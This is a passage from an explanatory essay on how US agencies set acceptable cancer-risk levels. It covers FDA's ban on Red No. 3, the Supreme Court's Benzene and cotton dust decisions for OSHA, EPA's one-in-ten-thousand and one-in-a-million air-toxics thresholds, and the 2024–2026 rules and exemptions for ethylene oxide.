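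FDA still revoked approval, "as a matter of law". Several commenters had argued that the clause should not cover a dye that does not damage DNA and causes tumours only through a hormone. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit had left that question open because FDA was still studying how Red No. 3 caused tumours. The agency has now said that the mechanism makes no difference. FDA had to ban Orange No. 17 despite its tiny calculated risk, and it is now banning Red No. 3 even though it does not expect the dye to cause any cancers in people at the amounts they eat.

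Even a ban this strict did not take effect automatically. By 1990 FDA had concluded that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's provisional approval for cosmetics. The approval for food and swallowed medicines was permanent, and FDA left it in place for another 35 years. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned in 2008 and again, with others, in 2022. *FDA Bans the Use of Red 3 Dye in Food* (Roguero Caler, 2025) reports that the group's president, Peter Lurie, called it a paradox that the dye was illegal in lipstick but legal in children's candy.

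Shops can still sell food containing Red No. 3 in late 2026, because the ban takes effect on 15 January 2027 for food and on 18 January 2028 for swallowed medicines. Some companies have acted early. McKee Foods, which makes Little Debbie snacks, has already removed the dye, according to WSOC-TV's *Owner of Little Debbie snacks will remove artificial food dyes*.

FDA applied the clause again in November 2026. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) reports that the agency is withdrawing its approval for marking fruit and vegetables with inks that contain methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals. The withdrawal takes effect on 11 January 2027, four days before the food ban on Red No. 3.

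## The Benzene decision and significant risk in US workplaces

In the 1970s OSHA applied its statute to workplace carcinogens almost as strictly as if it contained a Delaney Clause. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells the agency to set the limit for a toxic material that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a whole working life of exposure. OSHA reasoned that nobody could show a safe dose of a carcinogen, so it had to set every carcinogen's limit as low as industry could bear. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected this policy in a case about benzene and held that OSHA must find the existing risk "significant" before setting a limit.

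### A tenfold cut with no estimate of the gain

Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol. According to Justice Stevens's leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), OSHA adopted an existing voluntary standard in 1971 that limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. The limit was meant to protect workers from blood disorders, which everyone agreed could occur at 25 to 40 ppm.

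The evidence on leukaemia came later. By 1976 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, considered it proven that benzene causes leukaemia. NIOSH then studied people who had worked at two Ohio factories in the 1940s, and found at least five times the expected rate of the disease. It first told OSHA that exposures there had generally been no higher than 15 ppm. Evidence at OSHA's hearings showed that they had sometimes been much higher, so the study could not establish the risk of leukaemia at 10 ppm.

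Only one study offered evidence of leukaemia at or below the existing limit. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where it expected 0.2, and none of the three appeared to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. The probability of three or more such deaths by chance was about 1 in 900. But Dow's researchers declined to treat the result as proof. The three had probably worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

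OSHA nevertheless cut the limit to 1 ppm in February 1978, which would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. It did not estimate how many cancers this would prevent, because it thought the data too poor to relate dose to risk, and said only that the number "may be appreciable". An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most one death from leukaemia and one from another cancer every six years. OSHA put the cost at $266 million for equipment, about $200 million for the first year's operation and $34 million a year after that. If the witness was right, the recurring costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented ($34 million × 6 years ÷ 2 deaths).

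The witness's figure of two deaths every six years is less reassuring when converted to an individual worker's risk. Stevens puts the number of workers at about 30,000, which makes the risk 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. That is an average, and most of these workers breathed far less benzene than the law allowed. In one survey of petrochemical companies, only 7 of 496 exposed employees worked at levels above 5 ppm. Someone who spent a career at 10 ppm would have faced a higher risk, and the Act requires OSHA to consider a worker who is regularly exposed throughout their working life.

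OSHA rejected the estimate, partly because it distrusted the exposure data. It also thought the number did not matter. It wrote that because no safe level was known, it "must select the level of exposure which is most protective".

### The plurality's reading of the Act

The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, but no opinion explaining why had the full support of five justices. Stevens wrote for himself, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of what he wrote. Their reading of the statute went as follows:

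1. The Act defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".
2. OSHA therefore cannot issue a standard unless it finds that the workplace is unsafe without one.
3. "Safe" does not mean free of risk. Few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe, although both carry some danger. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm.
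4. Before issuing any permanent standard, OSHA must find that a significant risk exists and that a change in practices would reduce it.
5. The instruction to protect every employee "to the extent feasible" applies only after that finding, and determines how strict the standard should be.

Stevens also argued that if any risk at all justified the lowest feasible limit, as OSHA held, the agency could impose enormous costs for little or no benefit. NIOSH had published a list of 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively classed 269 substances as proven carcinogens. Stevens doubted that Congress could constitutionally give the agency that much power, and preferred a reading of the statute that avoided the problem.

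He found support in OSHA's own conduct. The agency had exempted workplaces below 0.5 ppm from most monitoring and medical examinations because it judged the benefit too small for the cost, even though its consultant thought the examinations were feasible at lower levels and its own theory implied that they would help some workers.

OSHA then had the burden of proving that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. This was a standard of proof, so OSHA did not have to show that a worker would probably die. In Stevens's view, the agency had not tried to show that the risk was significant, since it had asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit but never whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

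### Two examples of risk

Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant". But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant".

The millionfold gap between these figures comes mostly from comparing a single drink of water with regular exposure to petrol vapour. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each gives a lifetime risk of about 1.3 in 10,000. That is about one-eighth of the risk in the petrol example and more than 100 times the level FDA had chosen for cattle drugs. Stevens probably wanted an obvious contrast and did not do this calculation. The petrol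 example is also odd, because OSHA's benzene standard excluded the country's 795,000 petrol station employees.

Stevens did not mean either figure as a rule. He wrote that the requirement "is not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. Elsewhere he declined to say what findings would be enough to make a risk significant, and he accepted that the choice of level would rest largely on policy. Powell did not join the part of the opinion that contains the two examples, so only three of the nine justices endorsed them.

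Stevens also let OSHA make cautious assumptions about carcinogens, "risking error on the side of overprotection", as long as reputable scientists supported them. This is in tension with the burden of proof, because an upper-bound estimate of one in a thousand does not show that the risk is more likely than not to be that high. In practice the concession matters more than the burden, because it lets OSHA meet the test with cautious estimates.

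### Powell, Rehnquist and Marshall

Powell thought that OSHA could sometimes show a significant risk through expert opinion, without numbers, if no known method could give a reasonable estimate. He agreed that OSHA had not shown a significant risk for benzene, though he called the question close. He would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, and would have rejected spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected gain, a phrase close to the British test of gross disproportion. His best argument was that ignoring cost could leave workers less safe overall, because thousands of substances pose risks that OSHA could call significant, and a company that spends heavily to reduce one of them slightly has less to spend on the others.

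Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit on constitutional grounds. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in details but may not give away its power to make law, which Rehnquist argued it had done here. Congress had to decide whether the country should ever accept statistical deaths because preventing them costs too much, and it wrote "to the extent feasible". He called these words a "legislative mirage" because different members saw different things in them. For a substance with no known safe level, the phrase requires OSHA to be as protective as it can without specifying where to stop.

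OSHA had refused to set limits below 1 ppm in industries that might have achieved them, because different limits for different industries would be hard to administer. Rehnquist thought that if "feasible" could mean administratively convenient, it could also mean politically convenient. He would have struck down the sentence as it applied to such substances, leaving OSHA to choose between a safe limit and none until Congress acted.

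Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the plurality had invented its requirement. In his view, a general definition should not override the Act's specific provision that "no employee" should suffer material harm from toxic substances. Senators had attacked an earlier draft because it seemed to require workplaces with no risk. That draft contained the definition Stevens relied on, yet nobody in the debate suggested that it solved the problem. Congress addressed the complaint with other changes, including limiting the rule to "material" harm.

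Marshall's best point was that good data on lower exposures to benzene could not exist for years. Leukaemia can appear anywhere from 2 to more than 20 years after exposure, few employers had measured benzene in the air decades earlier, and many workplaces had come down towards 10 ppm only recently. Requiring a numerical finding in the meantime would put the burden of scientific ignorance on the people the Act was supposed to protect. OSHA would be unable to act unless it presented guesses as science.

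Marshall has the stronger argument about the text. The limit to "material" harm excludes trivial injuries but not small chances of serious ones, and the plurality had to find an exception for those in the word "safe". The plurality is more convincing about the consequences of having no such exception. Marshall answered that OSHA must still show that a limit is feasible, but feasibility depends on what an industry can afford, so a rich industry would have to spend more on a tiny risk than a poor one on a large risk.

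He also wrote that if the plurality would accept a rough calculation based on cautious assumptions, OSHA could issue "precisely the same regulation" with a different explanation. OSHA did this seven years later.

### Feasibility instead of cost-benefit analysis

The Benzene decision left open whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk. Textile companies raised that question in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc., et al. v. Donovan* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case over OSHA's limit on cotton dust. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. In 1970, a Senate committee reported that the disease affected as many as 30% of workers in some rooms of some mills.

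The companies lost by five votes to three, with Powell taking no part. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority, which included Stevens. The Court reasoned that Congress had required protection "to the extent feasible", and that in other laws Congress had said so when it wanted agencies to compare costs with benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reports that the new Reagan administration had asked the Court to delay its decision while officials considered changing the standard.

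Together, the two rulings require OSHA to set a new limit in two steps. It must first show that workers face a significant risk under the current limit. It must then lower the limit as far as the industry can achieve and afford, whether or not the last reductions are worth their cost, but it may stop once the remaining risk is no longer significant.

### One in a thousand as a working benchmark

OSHA had to decide what counted as significant, and the Court had given only two examples. One in a thousand was the obvious choice because three justices had said that a reasonable person might well consider such a risk significant, so a rule aimed at risks that high was likely to survive a challenge. The figure also fitted the Act, which concerns exposure over a working life. According to H2O, a publisher of open legal casebooks, OSHA tried to make its later rules conform to the plurality's language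 on risk, despite the split among the justices. The agency came to treat a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over 45 years as clearly significant, without declaring every smaller risk insignificant.

By 1987 researchers could also relate benzene dose to risk, which OSHA had thought impossible nine years earlier. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, followed a group of exposed workers and found 3.4 times the expected leukaemia deaths overall. The researchers then divided the workers by total exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years spent breathing it. According to *Benzene and leukemia*, the ratio of actual to expected leukaemia deaths rose steeply:

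- below 40 ppm-years: 1.1
- 40 to 199: 3.2
- 200 to 399: 12
- 400 or more: 66

Forty years at the old limit of 10 ppm adds up to 400 ppm-years, which would put a worker in the highest group. Forty-five years at 1 ppm adds up to 45 ppm-years, just inside the second group.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the limit of 1 ppm in September of that year, and this time the rule stood. The agency predicted that a working life at the new limit would still cause 10 deaths per 1,000 workers, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), and it went no lower because of feasibility. That prediction is ten times the benchmark. On the linear no-threshold model, it implies the following:

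| Benzene in air | Deaths per 1,000 over 45 years | Status of this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | about 100 | Limit from 1971 to 1987 |
| 1 ppm | 10 | Limit since 1987 |
| 0.1 ppm | 1 | NIOSH's recommendation |

NIOSH's recommended limit, reported in ISHN's *Study benzene reduces cell count in workers*, therefore matches the benchmark almost exactly. The legal limit allows an average risk of about 1 in 4,500 a year, well below the British ceiling for workers of 1 in 1,000 a year. But the lifetime risk at the legal limit is 100 times what EPA presumed acceptable for people living near benzene plants in its separate 1989 rule.

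The benchmark thus works mainly as a trigger for regulation. For example, OSHA's 2016 rule on silica, a mineral dust that causes silicosis and lung cancer, set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre. OSHA accepted that the remaining risk was above 1 in 1,000 because it did not consider a lower limit feasible across the affected industries. The test also allows drastic cuts where industry can manage them. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) lowered the limit for a chemical used in synthetic rubber from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm.

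### Limits for 428 substances at once

OSHA had regulated most workplace chemicals only once, in 1971, when Congress let it adopt existing limits without hearings. Before 1989 it had issued only 24 further standards for specific substances and three broader health standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). At a rate of 24 substances in 18 years, it would have needed more than 300 years to regulate 428 substances one by one.

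In January 1989 the agency tried to deal with them all in a single rule. It based the new limits on more recent recommendations from a private association of industrial hygienists (H2O, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*) and sorted the substances into 18 groups (Quimbee, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Occupational Safety*). The rule tightened many existing limits and created some new ones. It left 51 of the limits unchanged and raised one (OSHA, 1993).

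Companies and unions both sued, and in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. The court found that OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit and that the new limit would reduce it as far as was feasible. It dismissed the agency's explanations as "mere conclusory statements" (Eleventh Circuit, 1992). OSHA has enforced the older limits since March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

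Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO, the union federation that had brought one of the challenges, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the result was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought the judges should have left the uncontested limits in place. That would have kept much of the benefit without changing the legal test. Grouping similar chemicals saves an agency work, but each of the 428 limits still requires its own judgement about risk, and a company subject to a limit can reasonably ask to see the evidence for it.

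### Slower protection and the limits of OSHA's power

The main criticism of the significant-risk requirement is that people keep breathing a substance while OSHA gathers the evidence needed to regulate it. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that between 1978 and 1987, while the limit for benzene remained at 10 ppm, 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm.

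OSHA's later risk figure gives a rough idea of what this cost. If 45 years at 1 ppm causes 10 deaths per 1,000 workers, each ppm-year adds a risk of about 1 in 4,500. Suppose the 9,600 workers averaged 3 ppm for nine years, which is 2 ppm above the delayed limit:

9,600 workers × 2 ppm × 9 years ÷ 4,500 ≈ 38 deaths

The estimated number of deaths depends on the assumed average, and doubling the excess would double it. The Court did not cause all of the delay. Another court had blocked the rule before the justices ruled in 1980, and OSHA then took seven years to reissue it.

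The requirement can also lead OSHA to keep an old limit. After the cotton dust litigation, the agency reconsidered its regulation of mills that process cottonseed. According to a Justice Department brief, studies of American workers in these mills had consistently found some with impaired lungs at the exposure levels of the time. But in 1985 OSHA concluded that there was too little evidence of a significant risk, and the 1971 limit stayed in force.

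Defenders reply that without some requirement to find significant risk, only an industry's ability to pay would limit OSHA's power over it. This is a strong objection to OSHA's 1978 policy, under which evidence about the size of a risk made no difference to the limit, but a weaker defence of everything that followed. Stevens asked for a reasoned finding and allowed cautious assumptions, and OSHA got the benzene limit it had wanted once it supplied a risk estimate. Having to repeat that work for every chemical has slowed the agency more than the choice of one in a thousand as the threshold.

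The constitutional argument has also returned. *It All Started With Benzene (2024)*, an article in the Administrative Law Review, traces two modern doctrines to the 1980 case: nondelegation, which Rehnquist tried to revive, and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19, because Congress had not clearly authorised it.

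Allstates Refractory Contractors, an Ohio contractor, then challenged the statute itself, arguing that the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate" gave OSHA unlimited discretion over safety standards, such as those for scaffolding. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justice Neil Gorsuch would also have taken the case. In June 2025 the Court upheld a different delegation of power, in a case about telephone subsidies, by six votes to three. The majority kept the traditional test, under which Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

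These rulings leave OSHA's authority intact, though at least three justices want stricter limits on delegation. In July 2025 OSHA proposed narrowing the Act's general duty clause, which covers serious hazards that no specific standard addresses, so that it would not apply to dangers inherent in certain performances and sports. The proposal would not change the test for toxic substances.

The significant-risk requirement may now protect OSHA as well as restrain it. Stevens adopted it partly to save the Act from Rehnquist's objection that Congress had set no limit on the agency's power. If a later court dropped the requirement, as Marshall hoped, OSHA could act sooner against uncertain hazards, but its lawyers would need another answer to that objection.

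## EPA air and waste rules between one in ten thousand and one in a million

OSHA limits benzene inside factories, and EPA uses the Clean Air Act to regulate the benzene that escapes into the air outside. In section 112 of that Act, Congress told EPA in 1970 to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", but it gave no number. In 1989, after losing a court case about a different chemical, EPA settled on the two numbers it now uses. The first is a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is the presumed ceiling for the most exposed person. The second is 1 in a million, which EPA tries to reach for as many people as possible.

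### Risks near one in a thousand

For most of the 1970s and 1980s EPA made little use of section 112. Read literally, the section's requirement of an ample margin of safety might mean allowing no emissions at all of a carcinogen with no safe dose, which could close whole industries. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, write that officials avoided listing pollutants because a listing could trigger very expensive standards. In 1989 David Doniger, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), told Congress that EPA had set standards for only some industrial sources of seven carcinogens.

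EPA also left high individual risks in place when few people faced them. The National Academies list lifetime risks that the agency accepted in the early and mid-1980s:

- zinc-oxide plants and secondary lead smelters: 3 in 1,000
- elemental phosphorus plants: 1 in 1,000
- vinylidene chloride plants: 8 in 10,000
- Department of Energy sites releasing radioactive material: 7 in 10,000
- radon from uranium mill waste: 5 in 10,000

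EPA tolerated such figures because it expected few cancers in total. If 100 people near a smelter each faced a risk of 3 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 0.3 cancers over 70 years. In 1984 the agency withdrew proposed benzene standards for three kinds of source because it judged that both the risks and the possible reductions were too small to justify federal rules.

### The vinyl chloride ruling

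Vinyl chloride is a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. In 1976 EPA ordered plants to cut their emissions to the lowest level that the best available technology could achieve, a reduction of about 95%. It rejected a ban because the cost of closing the industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk.

EPA estimated that without controls, each year of exposure would cause between less than one and 20 cancers among the 4.6 million people living around the plants. At the top of that range, the average lifetime risk would be about 3 in 10,000 (20 × 70 ÷ 4.6 million). A 95% cut would lower it to about 1.5 in 100,000. EPA did not say whether either risk was acceptable.

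An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing a tighter standard and a long-term goal of zero emissions. The agency took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985 because no technology had reliably done better than the existing standard. NRDC challenged the withdrawal, arguing that EPA had to ban all emissions if it could not find a safe dose.

Eleven judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case and rejected both positions. Judge Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that Congress had not required zero emissions, but that EPA had wrongly based its limit on technology instead of health. A limit set that way could have almost no connection with safety. At the hearing, EPA's lawyer had said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit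 at 99 if industry could go no lower at a reasonable cost.

The court required two steps:

1. EPA must decide what level of emissions is "safe", looking only at the risk to health. It may not consider cost or technology. Safe does not mean free of risk, as the Supreme Court had held in the Benzene decision, but if EPA finds no acceptable level above zero, the limit must be zero.
2. EPA must then provide an ample margin of safety, and may set the limit below the safe level to do so. At this stage it may consider cost and feasibility.

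Bork justified the margin partly by the weakness of the linear no-threshold model. The model extends a straight line down from high doses, so it shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". EPA therefore needed room to judge how far to reduce the remaining calculated risks.

The court told EPA to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live", but named no acceptable level itself. It repeated the Supreme Court's examples of driving and breathing city air. These examples fit badly with the first step, in which EPA had to judge a chemical plant's risk without considering what the plant produced. People accept the danger of driving largely because cars are useful. EPA complained in 1989 that anyone would normally consider an activity's benefits before calling its risk acceptable. The rule does at least prevent the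 outcome in the lawyer's example, where a known harm becomes "safe" because it is expensive to prevent.

### Four proposals and two numbers

Marchant and Danzeisen (1989), in *Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, describe what followed as EPA's first explicit attempt to define acceptable risk. EPA (1988) proposed four ways to carry out the first step, using benzene as the test case:

- A: weigh all the health evidence case by case, with no fixed limit
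- B: accept up to one cancer a year from each category of source
- C: accept a lifetime risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person
- D: accept a lifetime risk of up to 1 in a million for the most exposed person

An activist newsletter, Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, objected that B would allow small groups to face risks comparable to Russian roulette. The arithmetic supports the objection. One cancer a year adds up to 70 over a 70-year lifetime, so if only 7,000 people were exposed, their average lifetime risk would be 1 in 100.

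The newsletter's attack on C was weaker because it applied the limit for the most exposed person to everyone. It multiplied 1 in 10,000 by the US population of 245 million and concluded that each pollutant could kill about 24,500 people. Almost everyone would face a much lower risk than the most exposed person. For benzene storage tanks, EPA later estimated that more than 99% of the 70 million people it modelled would face a risk below 1 in a million.

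Most public comments favoured options A or D. In September 1989 EPA combined parts of all four options. It took C's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 but made it a presumption that other health evidence could override in either direction. It also took D's level of 1 in a million and made it a goal for the second step.

EPA justified 1 in 10,000 by noting that it fell within the range of risks in a survey of everyday and regulated hazards and matched many of the agency's earlier decisions. Neither reason singles out that figure. The survey ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would also have qualified, and EPA had recently accepted risks as high as 3 in 1,000. The figure is better understood as a compromise that ruled out the worst of the earlier decisions without closing many plants, at a stage when EPA could not consider the cost of closure.

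### The procedure applied to an invented plant

Suppose a plant emits a gas that adds 5 in a million to a person's lifetime cancer risk for every microgram per cubic metre of air. The highest modelled concentration outside the fence is 80 micrograms, so the most exposed person has an added risk of 80 × 5 in a million, or 4 in 10,000. About 1,000 people live close by, 200,000 in the nearest town and 3 million in the surrounding region. The owner could install equipment that cuts emissions by 75%, 90% or 99%.

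| | No controls | 75% cut | 90% cut | 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the most exposed person | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in a million |
| Risk to each close neighbour | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Risk to each person in the town | 8 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.8 in a million | 0.08 in a million |
| Risk to each person in the region | 0.4 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.04 in a million | 0.004 in a million |
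| Expected cancers over 70 years | 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Cost per year | none | $2 million | $2.1 million | $7.1 million |

In the first step, EPA compares the highest risk with its benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The plant's risk of 4 in 10,000 is well above that, and a 75% cut would bring it down to the benchmark. EPA then considers other health evidence: how many cancers it expects in total, how the risk is spread across the population, how uncertain the estimates are, whether the gas causes other diseases, and whether nearby plants add to the exposure. It gives more weight to a risk from a proven human carcinogen than to an equal risk from a chemical with only limited evidence from animals. If none of this evidence justifies a different limit, EPA judges the risk acceptable after a 75% cut.

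That cut costs about $62 million for each cancer it prevents, but EPA is not allowed to consider the cost. If the owner could not afford the $2 million a year, the plant would have to close.

In the second step, EPA considers cost. Going from 75% to 90% would cost $100,000 more a year, or about $16 million per cancer prevented, and would bring the town's 200,000 people below 1 in a million. Going on to 99% would cost about $1.3 billion per cancer prevented and still leave the close neighbours above 1 in a million, so EPA would probably choose 90%.

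EPA's benzene decisions followed this pattern. The table uses EPA's figures for the highest risks, and its last column divides EPA's figure for the yearly cost of the next level of control by the number of cancers that control would prevent each year.

| Benzene source | Highest risk before the decision | Highest risk after | Cost of the rejected next step, per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
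| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | unchanged | about $100 million |
| Storage tanks | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about $130 million |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about $440 million |
| Leaking equipment | 6 in 10,000 | unchanged | at least $375 million |

Two of the four still had estimated risks above the benchmark. EPA accepted 2 in 10,000 for coke by-product plants, which recover chemicals from coal, because it thought its emission estimates were too high and the result was close enough to 1 in 10,000. For leaking pumps and valves, it had new evidence that plants emitted much less than it had assumed, and it guessed that the true risk was near the benchmark. These were reasonable uses of a presumption, but they show how much freedom it leaves the agency.

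### Residual-risk review and the 2008 ruling

Setting standards one pollutant at a time was still slow, and in 1990 Congress rewrote section 112. EPA now had to start with technology-based standards, which required the greatest reduction that industry could achieve in each category of source, taking account of cost. Within eight years, it had to assess the remaining risk in a second stage called residual-risk review.

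Rosenthal and colleagues report that the main House and Senate proposals of 1989 used a fixed level of risk to determine how strict standards should be, but that the final Act used one only to trigger further regulation. If the technology standard leaves the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA must set residual-risk standards. The Act also preserves EPA's interpretation of "ample margin of safety" in the 1989 benzene rule, citing the rule's page in the Federal Register.

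The trigger soon led to a dispute over plants that make organic chemicals. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2006) reviewed the agency's 1994 technology standard for the industry and put the highest remaining risk at about 1 in 10,000. Later that year, EPA decided to leave the standard unchanged. NRDC and a Louisiana group sued, arguing that EPA was obliged to reduce any risk above 1 in a million to that level.

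The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2008. The Act specifies when EPA must set standards and requires them to provide an ample margin of safety, but does not require them to reduce risk to 1 in a million. Congress had also preserved the 1989 rule, whose method allowed higher risks. The drafting history supports the court, since Congress had considered numerical limits and left them out. The trigger may therefore have no effect on emissions, because EPA can find a risk 100 times the trigger level, complete its review and keep the old standard.

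### Superfund clean-ups

EPA uses the same two numbers under Superfund, the programme Congress created in 1980 to clean up abandoned hazardous-waste sites. Under its 1990 regulations, the acceptable lifetime cancer risk at a site generally lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Where no other legal standard determines the clean-up goal, officials start from 1 in a million, the "point of departure", and may then accept a higher risk within the range because of cost, technical difficulty or uncertainty.

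The range also affects whether a clean-up happens at all. Under EPA guidance from 1991, action is generally unnecessary if a site's total risk is below 1 in 10,000, no other standard is broken and the environment is not at risk. A site at 9 in 100,000 may therefore be left as it is, while one at 2 in 10,000 may be cleaned up to 1 in a million, which would make its risk 90 times lower than the first site's.

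The programmes also measure exposure differently. For waste sites, EPA estimates a "reasonable maximum exposure", and for many years it assumed that a resident was at home 350 days a year for 30 years. In the benzene rule, it assumed continuous exposure for 70 years. For the same concentration in the air, the waste-site method gives a risk about 2.4 times lower, although both results would be reported as a lifetime risk to a highly exposed person.

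### The person at the fence

Critics of the air rules object that a company may have to spend millions of dollars to protect a "most exposed person" who may not exist. As Rosenthal and colleagues describe, the calculation assumes that this person lives at the factory fence, 200 metres from the source, and is exposed continuously for 70 years.

How much this exaggerates the risk depends on the site. If someone lives at the fence for 30 years and is at home for 16 hours a day, their actual exposure is about 29% of the assumed one (30/70 × 16/24). A calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would become about 3 in 100,000. The exaggeration can be much larger if the nearest house is a kilometre away. EPA has since reduced it by estimating risk in census blocks where people live.

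Using an average instead can hide far more. Before the 1989 rule, EPA expected coke by-product plants to cause about two cancers a year among some 70 million people. The average lifetime risk was 2 in a million (2 cancers a year × 70 years ÷ 70 million people), which on its own would have suggested almost no problem, but the most exposed person faced a risk of 7 in 1,000, 3,500 times the average.

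The hypothetical person is therefore the better basis for a limit on individual risk, even if the resulting figure is several times too high. But that figure is a poor guide to how much a control is worth, because it doesn't show how many people benefit. EPA's second step partly corrects for this by counting the expected cancers and the people whose risk is above 1 in a million.

### Ethylene oxide and a thirtyfold revision

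Uncertainty about a chemical's potency can affect the estimated risk much more than a person's location does. Ethylene oxide gas sterilises about half of all US medical devices, including many that heat or steam would damage. EPA set technology standards for commercial sterilisers in 1994. In its 2006 residual-risk review, EPA used a potency estimate from California's environmental agency and found that these standards provided an ample margin of safety.

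In December 2016 EPA published a new estimate of its own. According to HealthDay's *New EPA Rule Could Loosen Limits on Medical Device Sterilization Gas Emissions* (2026), the studies behind it found the gas 30 times more toxic to adults than scientists had believed, and 60 times more toxic to children. Calculated risk rises in proportion to potency, so a thirtyfold increase moved a plant whose highest risk had been 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000 with the same emissions. Any plant with a previous risk above about 1 in 300,000 was now over the 1 in 10,000 ceiling.

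In 2022 EPA identified 23 sterilizers as a risk to people living nearby, according to AP's *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical used to sterilize medical* (2026). Two rules followed in 2024:

- The April rule covered nearly 90 sterilizers and aimed to cut their emissions by about 90%. EPA set limits for gas escaping from storage and handling areas, which it had not regulated before, and required all but the smallest users to monitor emissions continuously. It also restored limits on one type of vent, which it had dropped in 2001 after explosions in the equipment that burned the gas.
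- The May rule covered more than 200 chemical plants, including those in the 2008 case. Yale E360's *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution from chemical* (2026) reports that it required better controls on ethylene oxide and chloroprene, another carcinogen, and air monitors along the fence for six chemicals.

Industry disputes EPA's 2016 estimate, and Texas regulators estimate that the gas is less than a thousandth as potent as EPA found. That difference is larger than the hundredfold gap between EPA's two thresholds. On the Texas figure, a risk that EPA puts at 1 in 1,000 would be below 1 in a million. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's use of its estimate in August 2024, in a case about another chemical-industry rule, but EPA is now reconsidering the estimate. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) lists reliance on the 2016 value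 as one of the agency's two objections to the sterilizer rule. EPA has also asked the public for newer evidence, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Proposes Changes to Ethylene Oxide Sterilizer Emissions Rule*.

### Exemptions and the argument for a single review

In July 2025 President Trump exempted about 40 sterilizers from the 2024 rule for two years beyond its deadlines. He also exempted more than 50 chemical plants that year and another 20 in July 2026, according to Yale E360. Lipton and Joselow (2026), in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, count 202 exempted facilities of all kinds, with about 3.3 million people living within three miles of at least one.

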